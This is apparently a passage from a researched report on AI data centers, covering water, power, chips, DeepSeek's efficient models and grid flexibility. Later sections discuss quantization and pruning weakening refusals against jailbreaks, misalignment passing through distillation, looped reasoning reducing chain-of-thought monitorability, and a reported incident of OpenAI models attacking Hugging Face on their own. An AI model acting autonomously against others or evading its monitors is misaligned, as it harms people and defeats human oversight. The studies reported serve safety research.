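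The move matters more for enforcement, because an American inspector cannot simply enter a building in Abu Dhabi, while the Emirati government could enter it, restrict it or seize the machines. American rules that depend on the site, such as a construction freeze or a requirement to report large clusters, may not apply there. A local developer that served only local users could avoid most foreign rules, so the host country's own requirements would matter most for companies like G42.

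### Whether power or chips will decide

Fishman thinks the United States can't currently compete with China on energy infrastructure and expects the gap to grow. Graylin argues that chip controls can't offset China's strengths in power, manufacturing and research. He writes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to 2–3 months while the controls tightened over several years. He also expects the controls to speed up the development of Chinese chips.

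The AI Futures Project gives chips much more weight. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15%, and it expected those shares to change little through 2027. It considers the need for energy "downstream" of the need for chips, since a data center without chips has no use for power. It estimates that export controls make computing about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. Electricity is only 5% to 11% of an AI data center's cost, so even free power would not come close to offsetting that increase.

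A country's computing capacity is the smaller of two amounts:

capacity = the smaller of (chips × speed per chip) and (power ÷ energy per operation)

A shortage of chips has limited China, while a shortage of electricity has limited many American sites. More electricity won't increase China's computing capacity until it has more chips, which supports the AI Futures Project's view for the next few years. Even so, a country with a small share of the world's computing need not be far behind. In the project's scenario, China puts two-thirds of its computing into one effort, which brings it close to the largest American company.

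Graylin's evidence is weaker than it looks, because Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American models while they could still rent Nvidia chips abroad and train on those models' answers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* says they had long relied on both methods, and both became harder in 2026. If Chinese models stay within a few months of American ones through 2027, his case will be much stronger.

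Electricity could become decisive later. The AI Futures Project thinks China may make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, or late in that decade if the United States enforces its controls strictly. It agrees that China would then be in a strong position. Even if Chinese chips still used 2.3 times as much energy as American ones, China could match 100 gigawatts of American data centers with 230 gigawatts of its own. It already adds more than twice that much generating capacity in a year, though much of it is solar and wind, which generate power only part of the time.

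## Tucson and Santiago: water limits and cooling

Developers can bring in chips and electricity from far away, but they nearly always have to get cooling water locally. In Tucson, Arizona, and Santiago, Chile, disputes over water led developers to redesign two large data centers without evaporative cooling, though both projects stayed at their original sites.

### Project Blue

Beale Infrastructure planned Project Blue for 290 acres of county land outside Tucson and asked the city to annex the site so that it could use city water. Most of that would have been reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater clean enough for cooling or irrigation but not for drinking. Beale offered $100 million for an 18-mile pipeline and a basin where reclaimed water could soak into the aquifer. The site would have used drinking water for up to two years, until the pipeline was ready.

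According to the City of Tucson's fact sheet *Project Blue* (2025), the first phase would have needed 250 to 350 megawatts and about 540 million liters of reclaimed water in an average year. With every phase and a possible second site, the total would have reached 900 to 1,300 megawatts and 2.4 billion liters. That much water is about 6% of the city's reclaimed water and 1.8% of its yearly water demand, based on figures in Beale Infrastructure's presentation to residents, *Project Blue* (2025). Customers were using only about 40% of the reclaimed water, but not all of the rest was spare, because some of it refilled aquifers or flowed into the Santa Cruz River.

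The city council unanimously rejected annexation on August 6, 2025, as AZ Luminaria's *Tucson City Council rejects Project Blue amid intense community pressure* (2025) reports. Critics doubted that the city could enforce Beale's promises, which included replacing all the water it consumed. Tucson had enough reclaimed water for the project, but Beale lacked permission to use it.

The county had already approved the land sale and rezoning, so Beale went ahead without the city. It switched to air cooling with a closed loop, which takes 4 million to 11 million liters to fill and needs new water every five to 10 years. Beale expects kitchens, bathrooms and other ordinary uses to need 21 million to 28 million liters a year, the Arizona Daily Star reports. That is about 5% of what the first phase would have used for cooling, and it will come from two new wells on the site. The council's decision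 greatly reduced the project's water use, but the project will now rely on groundwater instead of mainly wastewater.

It also reduced the computing the site can do. Beale did not ask for more electricity. It told the county that more of the same supply would go to cooling and less to computers, according to This Is Tucson, but gave no figure. If the PUE rose from 1.2 to 1.4, the first phase's 286 megawatts would support 204 megawatts of computers instead of 238, a loss of about 260 Nvidia Blackwell racks.

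Beale may also have lost its customer because of the change. County memos from 2023 named Amazon Web Services as the future operator. Three unnamed sources told the Arizona Daily Star that Amazon had left because it "can't live with air cooling" and that Beale was negotiating with Meta. Beale had not confirmed this when the article appeared.

State regulators voted 4 to 1 in December 2025 to approve the first phase's power contract, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *ACC approves TEP energy supply agreement* (2025). The utility is to begin service in 2027 and reach 286 megawatts by 2028. The Arizona Attorney General (2026) later filed a court complaint over the contract. Each of the two later phases will need its own contract, according to county board chair Rex Scott's *Chair Scott's Statement Regarding Binding Memorandum of Agreement Houghton Data Center Project* (2025).

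Kunichoff (2026) reports in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* that by December 2026 Beale had drilled the wells and said it could finish the first phase by the end of 2028. The city's fact sheet had given 2027 as the earliest opening date, with construction continuing into 2028, so the redesign may have caused little delay. In spring 2026, however, the contractor trucked in city water to keep down dust, the city revoked its meter, and work paused while the contractor looked for another source.

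### Cerrillos

Google planned to cool its data center in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, with groundwater from three wells. Chile's water agency had restricted new pumping rights for the aquifer in 2005 and banned them in November 2019, because existing claims exceeded the available supply. Google's subsidiary could still pump because it had moved older rights to the site.

Its model of the aquifer assumed a maximum of 169 liters a second, or 14.6 million liters a day. Evaporating that much would remove about 400 megawatts of heat, so normal use would probably be well below the maximum. At the end of January 2020, the water agency still would not rule out significant harm from a 60-centimeter fall in the water level. A week later, after the environmental agency asked for clarification, the water agency concluded that the project would probably make no difference, because it presumed that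 the previous owners had been pumping the same amount of water. They had not paid the fee for unused rights. The project received its permit that February.

The municipality and local residents challenged the permit. In 2022 Google proposed replacing the cooling towers with air-cooled chillers that would need no groundwater, and the municipality and 13 residents withdrew, according to Climate Case Chart's *Municipality of Cerrillos Google Data Center v. Evaluation Commission*. One resident, Claudia Fuentes Lizama, continued the case. In February 2024 the environmental court ruled in her favor on the aquifer (Segundo Tribunal Ambiental, 2024). The judges found that officials had relied on hypothetical reasoning and ignored climate change in a country with a decade-long drought. They annulled part of the permit and suspended the rest until a new evaluation was complete. Google's switch to air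 cooling did not settle the case because the company had not formally changed its permit.

Google abandoned that permit in September 2024 and started over with an air-cooled design, as Knobloch reports in *Potential environmental impact*. Chile had meanwhile changed its rules, including by raising the amount of fuel a site may store without an environmental evaluation to 1,000 tonnes. Civil groups have asked the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to demand that Chile explain the changes, according to Roa Núñez (2026) in *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones*. In October 2026 the environmental agency decided that the new $200 million project needs no evaluation, according to BioBioChile's *SEA resuelve que Google no debe pasar por evaluación ambiental* (2026). The court-ordered study of climate change and the aquifer may therefore never take place. Opponents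 now object to noise and heat, and they fear that stored diesel could leak into the aquifer, according to El Ciudadano's *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos* (2026).

The dispute changed the cooling method and contributed to a delay of more than six years. It cannot explain the whole delay, because the court declined to suspend the permit while it heard the case, and Google was apparently free to build until 2024. The effect on computing depends on whether Google also obtained more power for the chillers.

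### What it costs to save water

Air-cooled chillers save water but use more electricity than evaporative cooling, especially on hot days, when their compressors work hardest. According to a figure quoted in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), evaporative cooling at one technology company's planned sites in Louisiana would reduce electricity demand by 25% to 35% at the summer peak.

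The amount of water used for cooling varies widely. WRRC's *Water for Technology* (2026), slides from a conference in Arizona, gives an industry average of 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour for evaporative cooling. The first plan for Project Blue would have used only 0.2 to 0.3 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing, assuming the site ran at full power all year with a PUE of 1.2. This low average suggests the site would have evaporated water mainly in hot weather.

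The table applies these figures to a site with a 100-megawatt connection. The first two PUE values are assumptions, and the last follows from the Louisiana estimate.

| | Evaporative cooling | Dry cooling, yearly average | Dry cooling, hottest hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 to 1.85 |
| Power left for computers | 83 MW | 71 MW | 54 to 63 MW |
| Water per day at full load | 0.4 to 3.6 million liters | Almost none | Almost none |

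Without evaporative cooling, this site loses about 14% of its computing on average and 25% to 35% on the hottest afternoons. If the operator installs only as many computers as it can run on those afternoons, it leaves part of its grid connection unused the rest of the year. If it installs more, it has to slow some of them down during heat waves.

Water is therefore very valuable to a site that can't get more power. Even at 3.6 million liters a day, every thousand liters evaporated frees about 79 kilowatt-hours for computing. Desalinating that thousand liters takes only 3.5 kilowatt-hours, though the water would also have to be pumped a long way from the sea to Tucson.

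### Chips that run hot

Newer AI hardware makes the trade-off less severe. Ordinary servers need fairly cool air, which has to be chilled on a 38°C afternoon. Direct-to-chip cooling runs liquid through metal plates attached to the processors, and this liquid can be much warmer than that air. Nvidia has said that its Rubin systems can use water at 45°C, which a dry radiator can supply on a 38°C day with fans alone. The site in the table could then keep most of its 83 megawatts of computing while evaporating almost no water.

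Some of the trade-off remains. Many racks still contain parts that need cool air, and Tucson's record temperature is about 47°C, so a site there would still need chillers or some evaporation on the hottest days. Warm-water cooling also doesn't help a building full of ordinary cloud servers. The city's fact sheet describes cloud services as the main use of data centers, which may help explain why air cooling would have been a problem for Amazon.

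### Small yearly totals and large peaks

Many people think the concern about water is exaggerated, and the yearly totals strongly support them. Han and colleagues project that US data centers will withdraw 300 billion to 570 billion liters in 2030, or 0.6% to 1.1% of all withdrawals by public water systems. Those systems supply only a small part of the country's water, since most of it goes to farms and power plants. In Tucson, all phases of Project Blue on its main site would have used about as much water as two golf courses. Tucson Weekly's *'No Extra Water'* (2026) reports that researchers do not blame data centers for the cuts in Arizona's supply from the Colorado River. In GDA's *¿Qué tanta agua usan los data centers hoy en Chile?*, a Chilean newspaper asks how much water the country's data centers use today and answers, "for now, not so much."

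Data centers evaporate about 75% of the water they take, compared with 12% for other customers, so they return less of it. Han and colleagues therefore estimate that data centers will account for 4% to 7% of the water consumed by public systems' customers in 2030.

The timing of water use matters more, because a town has to build its pipes, pumps and treatment plants for the day of highest demand. Evaporative cooling uses most of its water on the hottest days, when residents are also using the most. A typical customer's peak use is 1.5 to 2.5 times its average, while a data center's can be three to more than 30 times its average, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026). Microsoft asked for up to 2.6 million liters a day at a site in Wisconsin that would use 87,000 on average. At 300 gallons (1,140 liters) a day per household, that average equals the use of 77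 homes, but the town would need to add enough capacity for 2,300.

Han and colleagues estimate that data centers in the United States could need 2.6 billion to 5.5 billion liters a day of new water capacity by 2030 if they use as much water per unit of computing as in 2024. New York City's supply averages 3.8 billion liters a day. The new capacity would be worth $7 billion to $58 billion, which the AI industry could afford but many small water utilities could not. If water use per unit of computing fell by 10% a year, the need for new capacity would drop by more than half.

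Even a developer that pays may have to wait for water. In Indiana, a technology company may be unable to run its data center at full capacity until 2031, when a water project costing more than $1 billion is due to finish. In Newton County, Georgia, where a developer requested 23 million liters a day, a representative of the water authority said, "we just don't have the water."

The critics are right about most yearly totals, but those totals are a poor guide to whether a particular town can supply a data center in July. Dry cooling reduces demand on the town's water supply but uses more electricity, often on afternoons when the grid is already strained. Han and colleagues suggest that operators evaporate water when electricity is short and run chillers when the water system is under strain. A site would need both cooling systems to do this, and it works only if water and electricity demand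 peak at different hours.

### Whether water favors some AI designs

In both disputes, limits on water changed the cooling system. In Tucson, they also reduced the computing available and may have led to a change of operator. Elsewhere, they can determine which site a developer chooses, because a town without spare capacity may take years to add it. These effects don't depend on which AI model the computers run. A model that needs half the energy per answer also needs about half the cooling, whatever its design.

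Scarce water gives developers a reason to prefer chips that tolerate warm liquid. They are already buying these chips because dense racks need liquid cooling, and would probably do so even if water were plentiful. Water scarcity affects the models indirectly. A site that gives up evaporative cooling has less power for its computers, so its operator has more to gain from a model that needs less computing for each answer.

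## DeepSeek: model designs that need less computing

The Chinese company DeepSeek designs models that need little computing for each answer and has published unusually detailed accounts of how they work. When DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, it performed about as well as leading American models, although DeepSeek trained it on only 2,048 chips.

### How DeepSeek-V3 saves computing

Most of the saving comes from a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token of text. Most layers of V3 instead contain 256 small networks, the experts, and a router that picks eight of them for each token, as *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). If the router kept picking the same few experts, the chips that hold the others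 would sit idle. DeepSeek prevents this by lowering the router's scores for overloaded experts and raising them for underused ones after every training step.

V3 also needs less memory for the text it has already processed. A model uses all the earlier tokens to generate the next one, and it stores two sets of numbers for each of them, called keys and values. This cache grows with the text, and the chips have to read it again for every new token. V3 instead stores one compressed set per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it, so the same chips can serve more users at once.

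DeepSeek did most of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Rounding errors can build up and spoil the training, so DeepSeek kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. It also scaled numbers in small groups, so that one very large value would not cause coarse rounding in thousands of others. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's.

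### Counting the operations

Developers estimate the computing in a training run with a standard formula:

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

During training, a model performs about six operations per active parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go into making the prediction, and about four go into working out how to correct the parameters. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A dense model of the same size, with all 671 billion parameters active, would have needed 6.0 × 10^25, or 18 times as many.

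DeepSeek's records support the estimate. The main training run took 2.66 million chip-hours. By that estimate, each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations a second, which is a plausible speed because it is about a third of the chip's peak for 16-bit numbers. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the whole training cost $5.6 million. That excludes earlier research and test runs, so DeepSeek spent much more on developing the model.

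The factor of 18 exaggerates the benefit, because a dense model of that size would probably be more capable than V3. A fairer comparison would be with a smaller dense model that performs equally well. Mixture of experts also saves no memory. The next token may need any of the experts, so the chips have to hold all 671 billion parameters. At 8 bits each, these take up 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes in a server with eight of DeepSeek's chips. The design suits developers short of power or processing speed better than those short of memory.

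### What came after V3

DeepSeek has since made its models sparser, meaning a smaller share of the parameters is active at a time. The table uses figures from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) and the same formula.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
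| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 |

The newer models save the most on long texts. With a million tokens of earlier text, V4-Pro performs 27% as many operations per token as the older V3.2 and needs 10% of the cache. V4.1-Flash activates 8 billion parameters while processing input and 16 billion while generating output, which suits agents because they process far more text than they generate. Its main cache takes 890 bytes per token, 1/437 as much as that of DeepSeek's first model. For a million tokens, its cache takes 0.9 gigabytes, while the first model's would take 389 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of five of the chips that trained V3.

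Most of DeepSeek's rivals also use mixtures of experts, including Mistral in Mixtral, Alibaba in Qwen3 and OpenAI in its open model GPT-OSS-120B. OpenAI's newest models also repeat some of their layers, which affects oversight in ways that mixture of experts does not.

### Chips, cost or power

DeepSeek designed parts of V3 around the chips it could get. It trained the model on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. Inside a server, these links carried 160 gigabytes a second, but the network between servers carried only 50. DeepSeek therefore sent each token to experts on at most four servers. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the company writes that it fitted each design decision to its hardware to improve performance and reduce cost.

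Google researchers had published mixture-of-experts language models years before the export controls, and companies with plenty of chips use them too, so a chip shortage does not explain the design. Saving money is a sufficient reason to use it. DeepSeek's report on V4.1-Flash still gives lower deployment costs as the goal and lists computing, storage and data transfer as the obstacles.

Power can hardly have influenced V3's design. The 2,048 chips draw about 3 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts each including servers and cooling. The electricity for the whole training would have cost around $310,000 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 6% of the price of renting the chips. DeepSeek would have needed 37,000 chips and 52 megawatts to train the dense version in the same 54 days. China's grid could easily have supplied the power, but DeepSeek would have had to find another 35,000 chips. V3 is therefore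 good evidence that scarce or expensive chips favor sparse models, but only indirect evidence of what scarce power would do. An operator with a small grid connection still benefits from the same savings.

### Energy per prompt and the rebound

The energy used by the median text prompt in Google's Gemini app fell by a factor of 33 in a year, from about 8 watt-hours to 0.24, according to Google's paper *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025). The measurement includes energy used by idle machines and cooling as well as by the chips.

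A median does not show how much energy the most demanding prompts use, and those prompts can account for most of the total. Suppose every request used 0.24 watt-hours, and 15% of them then became agent tasks at the International Energy Agency's figure of 50 watt-hours. The average would return to almost 8 watt-hours, erasing the year's savings.

Cheaper requests also attract more use, which economists call a rebound. Its size depends on the price elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly people respond to a lower price. If the energy and the price of a request both fall by a factor of k, and the elasticity is e, then:

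change in total energy = k^(e − 1)

With Google's factor of 33, total energy use would fall by 83% at an elasticity of 0.5, stay the same at 1, and double at 1.2. Nobody has measured the elasticity for AI well, but AI data centers' electricity use rose by about 50% in 2025 even as models and chips became more efficient. Some of that growth would have happened even if prices hadn't fallen, because companies were training new models and people were still discovering what AI could do.

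A site with a fixed grid connection cannot use more electricity, so the rebound there happens on existing machines. A more efficient model frees some of these machines, and new requests soon fill them. Safety teams benefit only if the company reserves some of the freed machines for them first.

### Who gains from efficiency

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of efficiency. The "access effect" lets more developers reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" lets every developer train a better model on the same budget. The impression V3 gave many people, that efficiency helps small developers catch up with large ones, is therefore only half right.

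Suppose a leader has 100 units of computing and a follower has 10. After a tenfold improvement in efficiency, the follower can train the model that the leader could train before. But the leader can now train one that would previously have taken 1,000 units, so it is still ahead by the same factor.

This reasoning assumes that everyone can use the new methods. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies with many more chips could adopt them, but those companies keep many of their own improvements secret. The leaders' advantage shrinks mainly when better performance stops being useful. For example, classifiers could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and larger budgets have improved them little since. In fields such as trading or litigation, where the aim is to beat an opponent, even a slight lead remains valuable.

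Dangerous abilities spread the same way. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to encounter most of them first and others to reproduce them later at lower cost. Governments can use the time in between to prepare defenses, but faster efficiency gains shorten it. When a developer publishes its model's parameters, as DeepSeek does, there is no delay, because others can use the model without training their own.

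Efficient designs also weaken rules that depend on the size of a training run. Training V3 used a third of the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations, while the dense version would have used six times the threshold. The standard formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 operations for V4-Pro, a much stronger model. That estimate omits later training and some of the computation that relates new text to earlier text, so the true total could be above or below the threshold. European regulators can designate a model below the threshold, but they would first have to identify it.

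### Compression and refusals

A developer can also reduce the resources a finished model needs to run, usually through quantization, which stores the parameters at lower precision. A 4-bit copy rounds each parameter to one of 16 values and takes up about a quarter of the original's space. Many laptops and phones can run such copies, and people other than the developer often make them. The developer's safety tests apply to the original, and a copy might no longer refuse the same requests.

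In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. In the "forced start" test, Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to a harmful request and let the model continue. In the "free start" test, the model wrote the whole answer to each of 400 jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into complying. The table shows the change in the share of harmful or compliant answers, in percentage points.

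| Test | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free start | −10.3 | −2.3 | +3.8 |
| Forced start | 0.0 | +6.2 | −1.6 |

Only two of the six changes are statistically significant. Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful answers more often (24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%), while Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreaks (34.8%, down from 45.0%) but also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. The 8-bit copies showed no significant change.

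Kaya then added random errors of the same size as the rounding errors. These had almost no effect on average, but reversing the real rounding errors reversed the change in behavior. The harm therefore depends on how a particular method rounds a particular model. A different 4-bit format did not change the behavior of Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.2-3B. A copy's general quality also did not predict its refusals.

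Other studies have also had mixed results. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B refused 30.7% of harmful medical requests, down from 37.3% for the original, although its accuracy on medical questions held up better than any other model's. Refusal rates varied far more among the five original models, from 10% to 75%. *Q-resafe* (2025) found that both 4-bit and 8-bit copies were less safe than the originals across several compression methods. Some of those methods retrain the model on extra data as they compress it, and that data can also weaken refusals. This may be why the 8-bit result differs from Kaya's.

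Pruning deletes parameters that seem to contribute little, and its effect on safety depends on which ones it removes. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues removed the roughly 3% of parameters in Llama 2 chat models that mattered most for refusals. The models lost much of their safety training but kept their general abilities. But *Pruning for Protection* (2024), by Hasan, Rugina and Wang, found that ordinary pruning of up to 20% of the parameters made several chat models more resistant to jailbreaks.

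Distillation can pass on a large model's faults along with its skills. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. A misaligned teacher produced misaligned students in the same way, even after the researchers filtered the data. The effect disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

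Each compressed version therefore needs its own tests, although none of this makes compression unsafe in general. A developer that offers five versions has to pay for five sets of tests. DeepSeek avoids part of the problem by training V4's experts for 4-bit storage during the later stages of training, when developers also train the model's behavior.

### Reasoning in hidden states

Mixture of experts does not hide a model's reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which has the same design as V3, drew attention as the first reasoning model to show users its whole chain of thought. But other ways of saving computing make reasoning harder to read.

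A model produces each token in one pass through its layers, and the number of layers limits how much it can work out in that pass. Reasoning models get around this limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, much as a person uses scratch paper, as Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* But every written token requires another pass, so long reasoning takes a lot of computing.

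Recurrent depth, also called looping, sends a model's internal numbers through the same layers several times before the model writes each token. This lets the model do more computing per token without adding parameters. Suppose looping doubles the computing per token but lets the model write 500 tokens of reasoning instead of 2,000. The model would need half as much computing in total, and a monitor would have a quarter as much text to read.

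OpenAI used this technique in part of GPT-6 Astra, according to *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026). Kahn links its appeal to customers' complaints about the cost of the best models, not to a shortage of power. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the decision "potentially reckless". In July 2026, several OpenAI models had attacked the company Hugging Face on their own, and Wildeford noted that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways to piece together what had happened. A log of the models' actions would have shown what they did, but much less about their reasons.

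OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, added that current frontier models have less than twice the computational depth of GPT-4, as reported in 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of an article by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. But OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessors'. Raschka attributes this to Astra's greater ability, since a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and needs less written reasoning to correct them.

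The best experiment so far gives each side some support. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) gave small looped models questions along with a user's guess at the answer, told the models not to reveal that they had used the guess, and checked whether a monitor could still tell. When one model looped eight times instead of its usual four, its monitorability score fell from 78% to 42% on logic questions and from 41% to 24% on science questions. The score hardly changed on five of the eight kinds of task. Looped models were also no harder to monitor overall than ordinary ones of similar size or depth. Moderate looping may therefore have little effect on monitoring, but a developer that keeps adding loops to reduce computing could make its models much harder to monitor.

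Models may write out less of their reasoning even without looping. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with better initial training can solve more problems without writing any steps, and that some architecture changes increase this ability. It predicts that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. A developer with unlimited electricity would face the same problem, and might face it sooner because it could train larger models.

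### The monitorability tax

Developers can keep reasoning readable if they are willing to use more computing. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. A developer can therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, and get similar performance with better monitoring. The smaller model uses more computing in total, and the researchers call this extra computing the "monitorability tax".

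The tax can be large. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 40 billion active parameters performs 80 trillion operations to write 1,000 tokens. If a model with 10 billion active parameters needs 8,000 tokens to do as well, it performs 160 trillion. This doubling is a safety overhead of 100%, as defined earlier, and a data center already at full power could serve only half as many requests.

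Retraining a model may take less computing than switching to another. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) first trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, which lowered its monitorability on difficult science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale. They then rewarded it for reasoning that carried more information about its answer, which recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the saving in tokens. On competition mathematics, the same training recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the saving, so the trade-off between readable reasoning and token use depends heavily on the task.

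## Phoenix and Northern Virginia: what data centers switch off

A more efficient model saves power all year, but many grids run short for only a few dozen hours a year, mostly on very hot afternoons and very cold mornings. A data center that can use less power in those hours may get its connection years sooner, but its operator then has to decide which jobs to slow or stop. A 2025 field test in Phoenix tried one way to choose them. In Northern Virginia, thousands of megawatts of data center load have disconnected from the grid within minutes because backup equipment reacted to a fault before anyone could decide.

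### The Phoenix test

The startup Emerald AI makes software that lowers a data center's power use on request. In May 2025 it tested the software on 256 Nvidia A100 chips in an Oracle data center, working with Nvidia, a local utility and the Electric Power Research Institute. The team gave every job a flexibility class, which sets how far the job's average speed may fall over three to six hours (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025, *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*).

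| Class | Largest allowed slowdown | Jobs in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Flex 0 | None | Inference that users wait for |
| Flex 1 | 10% | Some batch inference |
| Flex 2 | 25% | Some fine-tuning and batch inference |
| Flex 3 | 50% | All training from scratch, some fine-tuning and batch inference |

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Batch inference runs a model on a stored list of inputs, with no user waiting for the results.

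The software can cap the power each chip draws, which slows the chip slightly if the cap is mild and much more if it is deep. It can also take some chips away from a job, or save the job's progress and pause it. The team compared a "greedy" policy, which takes power from the most flexible jobs first and disrupts the fewest jobs, with a "fair" one, which spreads the slowdown across jobs.

On two days when local demand peaked, the software cut the cluster's power by 25% for three hours, with 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp back up. The team also ran 33 experiments with 212 jobs. No job slowed by more than its class allowed, and the Flex 0 jobs ran as normal.

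The mix of jobs limits how much power a site can cut. In one of the four mixes, 14 of the 32 servers ran Flex 0 jobs, four ran Flex 2 and 14 ran Flex 3. If power falls in proportion to speed, the largest steady cut within the limits is (4 × 25% + 14 × 50%) ÷ 32 = 25%, which equals the target. A mix with only four Flex 0 servers could have reached 37.5%. A site that mostly answers users in real time can cut much less power, unless it can send their requests elsewhere.

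Most of the paper's authors work for Emerald, and the team measured each job's behavior in advance, which a commercial cloud could not always do. The team's later tests removed some of these advantages but used fewer chips. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports on a London cluster of 96 newer chips drawing 130 kilowatts, where the software did not know which jobs were coming. The software cut power by about 30% within 40 seconds, and in other trials held cuts of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours. In another test, with 80 chips in Virginia and 80 in Illinois, the team capped the Virginia chips and moved a tenth of the simulated requests to Illinois. Answers from Virginia started about 30 milliseconds later than usual.

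A much larger trial was due in late 2026 at a Virginia site of nearly 100 megawatts, according to *Data centers can be good citizens* (Sivaram, 2026). Sivaram, Emerald's chief executive, adds that Google already has arrangements to reduce demand by about a gigawatt across the United States.

### What a few hours are worth

*Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues, estimates how much new demand American grids could take without new power plants if the new users accepted brief cuts. The researchers add a constant new load to each regional grid's past hourly demand. Whenever the total would exceed the highest demand that the grid has already met, the new load must drop by the excess.

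curtailment rate = energy given up in a year / (new load × 8,760 hours)

Suppose a grid's record demand is 100 gigawatts and new data centers add 10. If other demand exceeds 90 gigawatts for 100 hours a year, by an average of 4 gigawatts, the data centers have to cut their use by 400 gigawatt-hours to keep total demand within the record. That is 0.46% of the 87,600 gigawatt-hours they would otherwise use in a year.

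At a curtailment rate of 0.25%, the grids that carry 95% of US demand could take 76 gigawatts of new load, and at 1% they could take 126, Utility Dive reports. At 1%, a data center loses the equivalent of 88 hours a year at full power, while one that waits a year for a connection loses 8,760. A developer that connects a year earlier therefore comes out far ahead, even if it accepts such cuts for as long as the site exists. This is presumably why Google, Nvidia and Emerald founded an alliance in September 2026 to lobby for faster connections for flexible sites. In June, Sivaram writes, FERC told the six regional grid operators it oversees to make room for large customers that agree to limit their use.

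The Nicholas Institute, the Duke center that published the study, calls the result a "first-order estimate", and there are good reasons to think it is too high. The method treats each region as a single pool of power, but a spare power plant in Ohio can't help a substation in Virginia that is already at capacity. The necessary cuts are also sometimes very deep. In the example, whenever demand from other customers matches the old record, the data centers would have to cut all 10 gigawatts.

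Colangelo and colleagues cite research in which cuts of 25% for up to 200 hours a year would let the grid serve 100 gigawatts of new demand. Those cuts add up to at most 0.57% of a year's energy, close to Duke's middle case, but a site that can cut only 25% would not cut enough in the grid's worst hours. Data centers can also reduce demand on the grid without pausing jobs, by using on-site generators or moving work to other places, according to the American Public Power Association. In June 2026, utilities and data centers were still looking for common operating guidelines, according to *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026).

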